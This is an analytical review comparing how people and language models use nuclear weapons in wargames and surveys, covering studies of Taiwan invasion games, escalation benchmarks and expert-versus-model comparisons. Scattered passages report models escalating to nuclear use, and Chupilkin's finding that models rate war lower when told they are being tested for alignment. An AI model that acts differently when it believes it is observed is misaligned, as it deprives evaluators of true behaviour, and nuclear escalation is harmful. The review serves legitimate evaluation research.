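Cancian and Heginbotham recruited much more senior players for their 15 games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028. About a third of the 85 participants were generals or admirals, former senior officials, or senior scholars with government experience. The participants played in American, Japanese and Chinese teams.

The players commanded their countries' forces in the region. They controlled conventional weapons but had to ask their national leaders for permission to use nuclear ones. The control team played those leaders and approved every request, because it wanted to study as many cases of nuclear war as possible. The players did not know this. They were instructed to win "preferably without the use of nuclear weapons", but were also told that failure would have national and personal consequences.

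According to the full report, *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, 2024), the games ended as follows.

| Ending | Games |
|---|---|
| Ceasefire, with Chinese troops leaving Taiwan | 5 |
| Ceasefire, with China keeping part of Taiwan | 5 |
| Nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties | 3 |
| Chinese force on Taiwan destroyed, return to the pre-war position | 1 |
| No settlement before play stopped | 1 |

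Teams started a nuclear war in eight of the 15 games, or 53%. With so few games, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 79%. The count leaves out nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which damage electronics without directly killing people. Two Chinese teams opened the war with an explosion of this kind, which would have counted as nuclear use in SIGNAL.

The reason for nuclear use was much clearer than the rate. In 12 games the Chinese invasion began to fail, usually in the third to fifth week, and in seven of these the Chinese team used nuclear weapons to try to rescue it. In the eighth case of nuclear use, an American team had lost ships and aircraft early on and believed it was losing the war, although the control team thought the losses were normal and expected the Americans to recover. The American team fired more than a thousand warheads at China's nuclear forces,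 and several million American civilians became casualties in the exchange that followed.

Repeating the game also showed how much the outcome depended on the American response. When Chinese teams used nuclear weapons to save the invasion, two American teams withdrew from the war. One attacked China's nuclear forces but still conceded part of Taiwan. Another hit the Chinese troops on the island and restored the pre-war position. Three struck Chinese cities or targets inside them, and all three games ended in catastrophe. A single game would have shown only one of these outcomes, and its sponsors could easily have taken it for the natural course of such a war.

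The games were less useful for testing causes. Cancian and Heginbotham varied how freely American forces could bomb mainland China and whether China had low-yield nuclear weapons. That made six versions, each played only two or three times. Chinese teams were the first to use nuclear weapons five times when they lacked low-yield weapons and four times when they had them. These totals appear to include some of the high-altitude explosions. With so few games, a moderate effect of low-yield weapons could easily go undetected. The finding that American bombing of the mainland never led a Chinese team to seriously consider nuclear weapons is stronger, because it rests on what the players discussed as well as the count.

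The study did not try to estimate how likely nuclear use would be in a real war. Matthew Cancian (2025) points out in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* that political leaders might refuse requests for nuclear strikes because they fear escalation or moral condemnation. The players knew that somebody else would weigh the politics and morality of a strike, which may have made it easier to ask for one.

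So the 53% is a poor baseline for a model that plays a president but a better one for a model that advises a military commander, since it shows how often experienced people in that role recommended nuclear weapons. A fair test would give the model the same instructions those people received, including the assurance that its leaders would consider the moral questions.

### Smaller games, and repeats without people

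The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran a smaller experiment in 2023, which it describes in *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, defended an ally against a nuclear-armed rival whose scripted moves grew more violent over three rounds. Only one of the two groups of players knew how far the rival had built AI into its armed forces.

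No player used nuclear weapons, even after the rival had struck their early-warning radars and threatened nuclear use. In the last round, the group that did not know about the rival's AI chose stronger conventional attacks. CSIS describes the 24 options players could choose from as diplomatic, informational, military and economic, so the lack of nuclear use may partly reflect the options available. Even if every player could have chosen a nuclear strike, finding none among 29 players would rule out only rates of nuclear use above about 10%. CSIS acknowledges that it needs a larger and more varied group of players.

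Other recent games about Taiwan have had even fewer repeats. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) reports on two exercises. In one, the Chinese team used a low-yield nuclear weapon against Guam after American attacks on the Chinese mainland. According to *Confronting Armageddon*, this exercise was set in 2030, when China had a more developed arsenal than in the other, set in 2027. The arsenal might explain the difference, but so might the players, since CNAS ran each exercise only once.

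*Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) describes an exercise that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, designed to introduce nuclear escalation three weeks into a war. The exercise therefore can't show how often people would have chosen nuclear escalation. In a related project, the Heritage Foundation (2026) ran a scenario 100 times with one language model playing both sides, using data from a tabletop exercise. Each run randomly changed several political, military and strategic assumptions at once.

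The 100 runs are many more than anyone has managed with human players in a wargame about a war over Taiwan, but they add nothing to the human baseline because they show only how one model behaves under those instructions. A researcher who used them to judge whether another model was too aggressive would be comparing it with a model trained on text about people, not with human players.

### What the public says it would approve

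Survey experiments are the human counterpart of tests in which a model answers a single question. Each respondent reads one version of a scenario, and researchers compare answers between versions. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) used this method to test the strength of the nuclear taboo among Americans. According to its abstract, the study found only a weak aversion to nuclear use. Support for a nuclear strike depended largely on how useful people thought it would be militarily.

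Ordinary opinion polls, by contrast, had suggested that Americans had turned against using nuclear weapons on cities. War on the Rocks compares polls about the bombing of Japan. In 1945, 53.5% of Americans supported dropping both atomic bombs, and another 22.7% wished the United States had quickly dropped many more. By 2015 these shares had fallen to 28.5% and 2.9%, and 31.6% would have preferred a demonstration.

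Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in 2017 with a scenario about a modern war with Iran. About 60% of respondents approved of a strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to avoid an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers. People who regret a bombing from long ago may still accept a new one if they believe it would save their own country's soldiers.

People answer differently again when asked about a general rule. The Human Security Lab at UMass Amherst found that 83% of Americans thought another nuclear strike on a populated area should never be legal. Some people apparently want a rule against nuclear strikes on cities but would approve of breaking it in a hard case, although opinion may also have changed between the two surveys. Researchers could easily find the same gap in a language model if they asked it about the rule in one prompt and the hard case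 in another.

Surveys have also varied which country uses the weapon. An article in Lawfare describes survey experiments in the United States and India in which between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use against countries without nuclear weapons. Support was no lower when an allied or partner country carried out the attack than when the respondents' own country did. Schwartz (2024) quotes a different expectation from NSC 68, an influential American policy document from 1950, which predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union while many people abroad would doubt that it was just.

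The models in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark reacted much more strongly to the country's name than the survey respondents did, choosing nuclear options three times as often for North Korea as for the United States. But the surveys asked people to judge friendly countries, so they do not show what Americans would recommend if they had to play as North Korea, which is the comparison needed for the benchmark.

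### How widely the human rate varies

The table summarizes the main results. The last two rows show approval in surveys, which is a weaker act than ordering a strike in a game, so they are not strictly rates of use.

| Study | Who decided | Situation and options | Unit of count | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues, scenario 1 | Teams of mixed background | Rival seizes a region; 16 actions | Team plans | 0% |
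| Schneider and colleagues, scenario 2 | Same | Rival invades; 16 actions | Team plans | 9% (21% with only the exploit) |
| CSIS | Security professionals | Scripted attacks; 24 options | Players | 0% |
| Cancian and Heginbotham | Experts, many of them senior | War over Taiwan; commanders request nuclear strikes | Games | 53% |
| Reddie and Goldblum, game | Laboratory and online recruits | Five-round contest for points | Games | 73% |
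| Reddie and Goldblum, game | Same, nuclear-armed players only | Same | Players who used them first | 36% |
| Reddie and Goldblum, survey | Survey respondents | Any number of recommendations | Respondents | 33% (64% with smaller weapons) |
| Reddie and Goldblum, survey | Same | Top recommendation only | Respondents | 9% (15% with smaller weapons) |
| Sagan and Valentino | American public | Strike to avoid invading Iran | Respondents who approve | 60% |
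| Lawfare | American and Indian public | Strikes on targets without nuclear weapons | Respondents who approve | 37% to 54% |

Models look ten times as dangerous as people if Payne's 95% is compared with the 9% from Schneider and colleagues, but only slightly more dangerous if it is compared with SIGNAL's 73%. SIGNAL is the better match, because its players also competed to win over several rounds against live opponents. But SIGNAL's players faced no threat of national destruction and no random accidents, and the models in Payne's tournament had no third player to ally with. It is unknown how much of the remaining gap comes from the players and how much from the rules.

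The situation seems to affect nuclear use at least as much as who is deciding. The most senior players in the table, who took part in the games about Taiwan, used nuclear weapons far more often than the mixed teams in the hacking game. Their different situations are a more plausible explanation than experience making people reckless. The Chinese teams were losing a war that they thought their government might not survive, whereas the mixed teams had only just been invaded and had many conventional options left.

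### Points to win and nothing to lose

Defenders of wargames often argue that players take their decisions more seriously than people who fill in a survey. In the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks* (2019), Reddie says that a survey respondent has "no skin in the game", while a player can win or lose. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) make the related criticism that earlier surveys used fictitious scenarios without real political stakes or context.

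SIGNAL gave its players something to win, but they lost only territory and points if a nuclear war began. Such stakes may make people try harder without making them more careful. A president would also have reasons to avoid a massacre, which a points system can easily leave out. Some players cared about this anyway. In the hacking game, players wrote that they wanted to "avoid catastrophic losses and deaths", although the game did not punish them for causing any. In the games about Taiwan, many players said they were committed to not using nuclear weapons, even though their instructions were to judge only military usefulness.

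Real stakes might make people more cautious, as they made Khrushchev, but they might also make a leader who expects to be overthrown more willing to take risks.

League and Dawson warn that games bias people towards action, and Michaels argues that designers often build nuclear use into their scenarios. The results suggest that this bias depends heavily on the design, and that being in a wargame is not enough to make people escalate. In the first scenario of the hacking game, teams relied mainly on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations. Even after an invasion, only 37% invaded in return. In the first round of *Algorithmic Stability*, no player used military measures alone.

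However, neither of these games had a live opponent. In the hacking game, a team that chose sanctions never saw the enemy ignore them. The scripted rival in *Algorithmic Stability* did keep attacking, and the players still stayed below the nuclear threshold, though their menu of options may have given them little choice. In SIGNAL and the games about Taiwan, players had to deal with the results of their earlier moves, and nuclear use was much more common. Researchers could test whether this explains the difference by letting some teams in the hacking game play several more rounds against a live opponent.

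### Standing in for leaders

No study in the table includes a serving head of state. Researchers have to use substitutes, and the evidence on how much that matters is mixed. Reddie and Goldblum found only negligible differences between SIGNAL games with more and fewer players with elite traits such as education and expertise. They cite work by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer that also found little evidence of a gap between elites and the public.

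Players who said they knew about nuclear issues had about 26% lower odds of using nuclear weapons first, though this result could be due to chance. Women had 28% lower odds than men. But each additional player with a national security background raised the odds of high-yield nuclear use in a game by about 40%. Reddie and Goldblum tested many such characteristics, so one or two of these results could have appeared by chance.

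UMass Amherst compared the general public with Americans who had military training. The two groups were equally likely to say that strikes on populated areas should never be legal. Much stricter conditions for any launch had the support of 56% of the public and 55% of the military group. This suggests that the two groups have similar principles, but it does not show that they would behave alike in a crisis. Ludvik's comparison of officials with Stanford students suggests that experience can make players much more cautious.

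Knowledge of the country may matter more than seniority. In the games about Taiwan, most of the China specialists thought Chinese leaders would abhor using nuclear weapons against people they regard as compatriots, but only about a quarter of the people playing China were specialists. A team of China experts might therefore have used nuclear weapons less often, although the specialists disagreed about what those leaders would do if they feared losing power.

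The studies with the most senior players tend to have the smallest samples. Cancian and Heginbotham arranged 15 games, while SIGNAL reached 425 by recruiting online and simplifying the rules. Combining the two with the second scenario of the hacking game would give a rate of about 60%, but more than three-quarters of the cases would come from SIGNAL, where people played for points on a map of hexagons.

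## Experts and language models in the same wargame

People have used nuclear weapons in anywhere from none to nearly three-quarters of cases, depending on the game, so comparing a model's rate with a human rate from a different game is not very informative. A direct comparison gives people and models the same briefing and the same options. Few researchers have tried this, and in the best-known study, no one could use nuclear weapons.

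### A standoff near Taiwan

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) describe *Human vs. Machine* as the first in-depth comparison of experts and language models in a wargame. In the conference version, 107 people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds played in 21 teams, and the models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A later version has 214 people in 48 teams and adds GPT-4o.

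In the game's fictional 2026 crisis, Chinese militia boats are crowding an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait and have fired light weapons at a helicopter. The American commander wants permission to use a new AI defence system that can choose targets and fire by itself. Each team plays officials just below cabinet rank who advise the president. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis. The team can then choose any number of seven orders, including firing at nearby Chinese vessels, holding fire unless fired upon and letting the AI system fire automatically.

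In the second move, the AI system has fired on the militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen, whatever the team recommended in the first. The team chooses from 14 responses, ranging from diplomacy and economic incentives to invasion. Nuclear weapons are not an option in either move. Because the first move has no effect on the second, the game is closer to a pair of survey questions than to a contest like Payne's.

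The researchers randomly varied the AI system's accuracy, the crew's training and China's reaction to the deaths. China either called for calm or moved to take control of the sea and airspace around Taiwan.

In the simulated games, one model played a whole team of six. Its prompt described each player's background and told the model to be as accurate as possible about how humans would behave. The model wrote about 1,050 words of discussion before each decision. Lamparth and colleagues ran 80 such games for each version of the setup. This tested how well models imitate experts rather than what the models would advise, since a model might predict that a team of officials would open fire and still recommend against it.

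### What counts as a match

Lamparth and colleagues counted an action as a match if a model and the human teams chose it at rates that did not differ significantly. The table shows how many of the 21 actions matched.

| Version | Human teams | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 21 | 13 | 8 | not tested |
| Later | 48 | 16 | 10 | 9 |

The most capable models matched the experts on the fewest actions. Even where a model and the experts matched, there may still be sizeable differences in how often they chose an action, because the samples were too small to detect them. If people and a model each choose an action about half the time, a comparison of 21 human teams with 80 simulated games can detect only differences of about 24 percentage points or more. With 48 human teams, the figure is about 18 points.

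The researchers also plotted each game's full set of choices. The models' games overlapped with the experts', while randomly generated choices fell elsewhere. The models therefore imitated a team of officials much better than chance, but that is a fairly easy standard to meet.

People and models both changed their responses depending on how China reacted to the deaths. In the published version of the study, the two models also responded to the AI system's accuracy, but there was too little evidence to tell whether people did. In the later version, accuracy had no clear effect on people or models, but GPT-3.5 now responded to the crew's training. Since these results changed between versions, small differences between people and models deserve little weight.

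The models' most consistent difference from the experts was a stronger preference for holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 also used the AI system more often than the experts did, but only to pick targets, with a human deciding whether to fire. In the published version, GPT-3.5 more often let the system fire by itself. After the accident, the models were more likely than the experts to increase defence production. According to the published version, the models were more ready to escalate in the first move. According to the later version, their use of the AI weapon could lead to more escalation, but they also avoided striking first.

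The models also differed greatly from one another. GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4, and to call up reserves or start a draft 52 points more often.

### How discussion made the models more aggressive

Lamparth and colleagues measured aggressiveness by subtracting the number of de-escalatory actions in an answer from the number of aggressive ones and adjusting for the total. They classed 12 of the 14 responses in the second move as aggressive, including defending, gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo, so a team with a high score is not necessarily warlike. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use the score only to compare players.

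The length of the simulated discussion had a large effect on the score. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decided without discussion, they apparently scored below the experts. With longer discussions, they chose passive options less often and their scores rose towards the human level, while GPT-4o's score rose above it. So the study could support the claim that models are less aggressive than experts or the claim that they are more aggressive, depending on the model and the length of the discussion.

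Discussion also made the models less like the experts, who chose fewer actions while the models chose more and more. The researchers chose 1,050 words of discussion for the main comparison after seeing these results. That was a reasonable compromise, but it means that part of the agreement on aggressiveness comes from tuning.

The models simulated discussion between players poorly. The simulated players usually spoke once, named an option and agreed with each other, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the players had to argue did not help, although GPT-4's discussions were better than GPT-3.5's.

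When the prompt included the president's priorities, GPT-3.5 was 17 points more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. GPT-4 was 24 points less likely to choose the option of holding fire unless fired upon. Perhaps both models gave most weight to the first priority, protecting American lives. All the human teams had these priorities, so it is unknown whether including them affected experts in the same way.

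Later papers tend to simplify the study's findings. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) lists it among work showing that language models escalate and give inconsistent answers in simulated crises. Jensen and colleagues are more careful, writing that models "can be more aggressive" than experts and that the game had no nuclear options. Neither mentions that the result depended on simulated discussion. The study's three models are also long out of date.

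### Newer models and students

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six much more recent models with students on American graduate courses. Each group of students played a country or organisation in one of four simulations, covering the Middle East, US–China tensions over trade and Taiwan, the Arctic, and a wildfire in the United States. In each round, a group chose one economic, one security and one political action from lists of three to six options. The models had the same reading material and lists.

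In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25% (Grok 4.1) and 54% (Gemini 3) of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Solopova and colleagues conclude that models start close to human decisions and diverge as a scenario becomes more complex.

The design may explain much of this fall, because the wildfire simulation, where people and models agreed most, had only one round. It apparently supplied 18 of the 63 decisions in the first round and none of the 45 in the second. Gemini matched the students on 34 of the 63. If it matched them on all 18 wildfire decisions, which is the extreme case, it matched them on only 16 of the other 45 first-round decisions, almost the same as its 15 out of 45 in the second round.

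The students also discussed the results of the first round before choosing again. The models do not seem to have had this chance, because the prompt printed in the paper calls for both rounds of decisions, for every country, in a single answer. If so, the students were reacting to events in the second round, while the models had planned that round in advance.

Someone choosing at random from three to six options would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round. But two groups of people might not match often either. Each role seems to have had just one group of students, so nobody knows how often two groups would have agreed. If they would have agreed half the time, Gemini matched the students in the first round (54%) about as often as another group of students would have.

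Both people and models chose more severe actions in the second round. This is weak evidence of a shared tendency to escalate, because the instructors wrote the lists of actions, and harsher lists in the second round would have the same effect. The models' explanations were mostly in cooperative terms, and about a third dealt mainly with stability and de-escalation. The models included a version of GPT-5.2, the model that crossed the nuclear threshold in every deadline game of Payne's tournament. Solopova and colleagues do not report a rate of nuclear use or analyse the students' reasons.

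### When both sides could go nuclear

There is very little evidence from people and models facing the same nuclear decision. In one small survey experiment, 113 people and two early models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, read warnings about a possible North Korean attack and decided whether to strike first. In the last scenario the data suggested a low risk, but some participants also had an AI adviser that put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended a strike. About 9% of people struck without the adviser, compared with 31% of those whose adviser had been reliable until then. Neither model struck in any of its ten runs without the adviser, but with it GPT-3.5 struck in nine and GPT-4 in four.

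In that scenario, GPT-3.5 launched more often than people only when it had bad advice. Across all five scenarios, though, it launched significantly more often, and apparently at a lower estimated risk of attack. Ten runs are too few to say much about either model, and most of the people had no relevant expertise. The result about people may matter more, since armed forces are more likely to use AI as an adviser than to let it decide. People who had already seen the adviser make a serious mistake launched at about the same rate as those who had no adviser.

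Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, makes a much broader comparison. It describes hundreds of model runs of future wars involving the United States and China, and reports that human tabletop exercises supported the main finding from those runs. Nuclear use was most plausible when a state was about to lose a conventional war in the region, but before its survival was at stake. The article gives no rates for people or models. The human and model results are also not independent, because Keay gave the model lessons from wargames along with doctrine and historical cases, so it may have repeated what people had already concluded. The finding does fit Cancian and Heginbotham's human games about Taiwan, in which most nuclear use came from Chinese teams trying to save a failing invasion.

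A model can also appear too cautious. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries play against ChatGPT 4.0, which played Russia. In the scenario, described in *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), Russia anchors a drilling platform near Svalbard, in waters where Norway has exclusive economic rights. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged media footage, but it never made a nuclear threat.

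Four outside experts on Russia reviewed the game. The experts and attachés recognised the mixture of legal claims, deniable action and limited force, but some thought the model was too measured. They expected a real Russian leadership to be more volatile and to make theatrical threats. Wolfe suggests that this was partly because the prompt penalised escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. In Payne's tournament, a side gained territory by escalating further than its opponent. This difference supports League and Dawson's view that the goals of a game drive escalation, although the model and the scenario were also different.

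The people in the NATO game were the model's opponents, with different goals, options and information about their own side, so their moves are not a human baseline for the model's. Expert opinion about whether a move seemed Russian is useful, but it doesn't show what people would have done in the model's position. To find out, the institute could ask Russia specialists to play Russia with the model's instructions, against similar NATO teams.

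Jensen and colleagues call for a human baseline for their Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark but did not collect one, because experts can disagree starkly and a baseline would need answers from a wide range of people. Collecting one would take effort but is feasible. For one country in the deciding role, 20 answers to each of the 76 escalation scenarios would require about 100 experts answering 15 questions each. Asking some of them again a few weeks later would show whether people are more consistent than the models.

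### A thousand runs of one player

Running one model many times is not equivalent to recruiting many people, even when the model and the people play exactly the same game. Repeated runs can give a very precise result that is still wrong because they all share the model's bias. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

Suppose that 50% of human teams would open fire in a certain scenario, and that a model told to imitate them does so 70% of the time. After 1,000 runs, a researcher would know the model's rate to within about 3 percentage points, but it would still be 20 points too high as an estimate of the human rate. If *b* is the model's bias, *σ*² is the variance of a single run and *n* is the number of runs, the expected squared error is

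*b*² + *σ*²/*n*

More runs reduce only the second part. To find the bias, researchers need human players or some other outside standard.

In the Taiwan Strait game, Lamparth and colleagues found no significant difference between simulated teams described in the prompt as "strict pacifists" and teams described as "aggressive sociopaths". This result casts doubt on using prompts to vary the players, a kind of control that League and Dawson count among the advantages of AI players. Newer models may follow such descriptions better, but they could also turn them into caricatures. Using models from several companies would add some variety, provided that the models do not share the same biases.

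A model can also match the average human decision without matching how much human teams vary. If half of all human teams always open fire and the other half never do, a model that fires in a random half of its moves will match their overall rate on any single move. Over two moves, however, half of the human teams will fire both times, but only a quarter of the model's runs will. Cohen (2026) similarly objects in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how odd people are.

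Lamparth and colleagues' two-move wargame offers some evidence on how well a first move predicts the second. Among the human expert teams, 94% of those that were aggressive in the first move were aggressive again in the second, compared with 65% of those that first chose de-escalation. The gap was similar for GPT-4 (99% and 73%) but smaller for GPT-3.5 (98% and 85%) and GPT-4o (100% and 86%). The first move therefore predicted the second somewhat better for the experts than for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, though the margins of error are wide.

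People also decide in groups, where they argue, change their minds and sometimes defer to whoever has the highest rank. A model can imitate this by writing six parts in a discussion, but it is still only one player. In the NATO game, the attachés had 30 minutes to reach a majority decision, or the alliance took no action that turn. The model produced a unified Russian decision every time. A committee's failure to agree may prevent a rash move or delay a necessary one, and a lone model has no equivalent. Researchers could separate the effect of the group from the effect of being human by giving the same scenario to individuals, teams and models.

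### Known endings and recognised tests

In a replay of the Cuban missile crisis, most experts could describe the ending as well as the models can, but a model may recite it without using the facts in the scenario. League and Dawson propose starting with an exact historical scenario and changing it a little more each time to find the point where a model stops reciting. A model that still chose a blockade of Cuba when the missiles were already being shipped back to the Soviet Union would clearly be reciting.

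Jensen and colleagues reduced this problem by taking situations from the scholarly literature and removing identifying details. Fictional crises avoid it only for a while. Lamparth and colleagues put their data and materials online, so newer models may have learned from the study. Their scenario is also set in the spring and summer of 2026, which has now passed, so a model with recent training data could tell that the events never happened. Anyone repeating the comparison with current models should write a new crisis and keep it private until testing is over.

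Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Chupilkin asked 20 models to play the leader of a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military victims, and economic cost. In half of the prompts, Chupilkin added a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, the average rating fell from 21 to 7, and every model gave lower ratings on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average fell from 27 to almost zero.

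The sentence also changed which fact influenced the models most. Without it, the chance of success ranked first for 17 of the 20 models, and with it, civilian victims ranked first for 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. The weight they gave to civilians did not clearly increase overall.

Chupilkin does not claim that the models were being deceptive. The sentence also strongly hinted at the desired answer, and people might have reacted to it too, but the experiment had no human participants. The experiment shows how much a test's wording can change the result, although in the Taiwan Strait game, telling GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only role-playing made no measurable difference. Chupilkin's experiment does not show that models notice tests without being told, or what they would do if they did. A model might become more peaceful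 if it suspected a safety test, or launch more freely if it thought it was playing a board game.

Having human players and models play the same wargame can show whether the models behave like the human players. But because neither would suffer in a war they start in the game, it can't show whether either behaves like a president whose own country is in danger.

### Whether a game without people is a wargame

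Panda and Reddie go further and argue that treating games between language models as wargames is a "category error". In their view, the purpose of a wargame is to study human judgement under pressure rather than to find the best move. Researchers want to know, for example, which intelligence reports a player ignores or whether being in a team makes people more aggressive. The discussion after a game is so important because players can explain what they were thinking. Games without human players provide none of this evidence, however many times researchers run them.

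This is a strong argument against using AI games to predict how human leaders would fight. Payne's tournament cannot show how often American and Chinese leaders would use nuclear weapons. The argument is much weaker against Payne's own purpose, which was to learn what the models decided and why, including how far they trusted an opponent and how well they judged its intentions. If officials consult models in a crisis, the models' tendencies matter even if they differ completely from human ones. Panda and Reddie accept this use, so the disagreement is smaller than the phrase "category error" suggests.

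The reasons for a model's choice are harder to study than the choice itself, because the reasons it writes down may not be the real ones. League and Dawson list falsely reported reasoning among the known problems with AI players. Chupilkin's method partly avoids this problem by changing one fact at a time and measuring how the answer changes. Researchers could use the same method with human players, who also give unreliable accounts of their motives.

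League and Dawson think the definition of a wargame should cover any decision maker, human or not. They expect people and AI systems to make strategic decisions together, in which case a game with only human players would leave out part of the process. Their more practical proposal is to calibrate AI players by measuring how far their choices depart from an outside standard. The standards they suggest are the mathematically best strategy in a simple game, decisions in historical crises, and the choices of human players. They also argue that researchers should judge AI players against human play rather than perfection.

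Each standard covers only part of the problem. People usually don't follow the best strategy on paper, and a model given a historical case may recite what happened. Human players are the most direct standard, but a model that matched them would be calibrated to players rather than heads of state. The correction might not carry over to another model, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed widely in the same game. It would be even riskier to calibrate a model on blockades and air strikes and then trust its rate of nuclear use, because, as League and Dawson point out, there are no data on decisions at the top of the escalation ladder.

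Matlin (2026) is stricter, arguing in *Position* that open-ended games with language models are useful for finding faults in models that might influence decisions, but should not inform military planning or policy without a safety case, a documented argument that others can audit. One concern is that the same model may act as both player and referee. It would then decide what a player attempts and what happens as a result, so its rulings could escalate a crisis even if the players were cautious.

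Panda and Reddie recommend using models in games with human players to write scenarios, prepare answers to players' questions and help the control team judge unusual moves. This would save a lot of work and make repeated games cheaper. But if a model writes the events that put pressure on the players, its biases could raise or lower the human rate of nuclear use. Researchers who want a human baseline should therefore fix the scenario and rulings in advance, use the same ones for people and models, and report which parts a model wrote.
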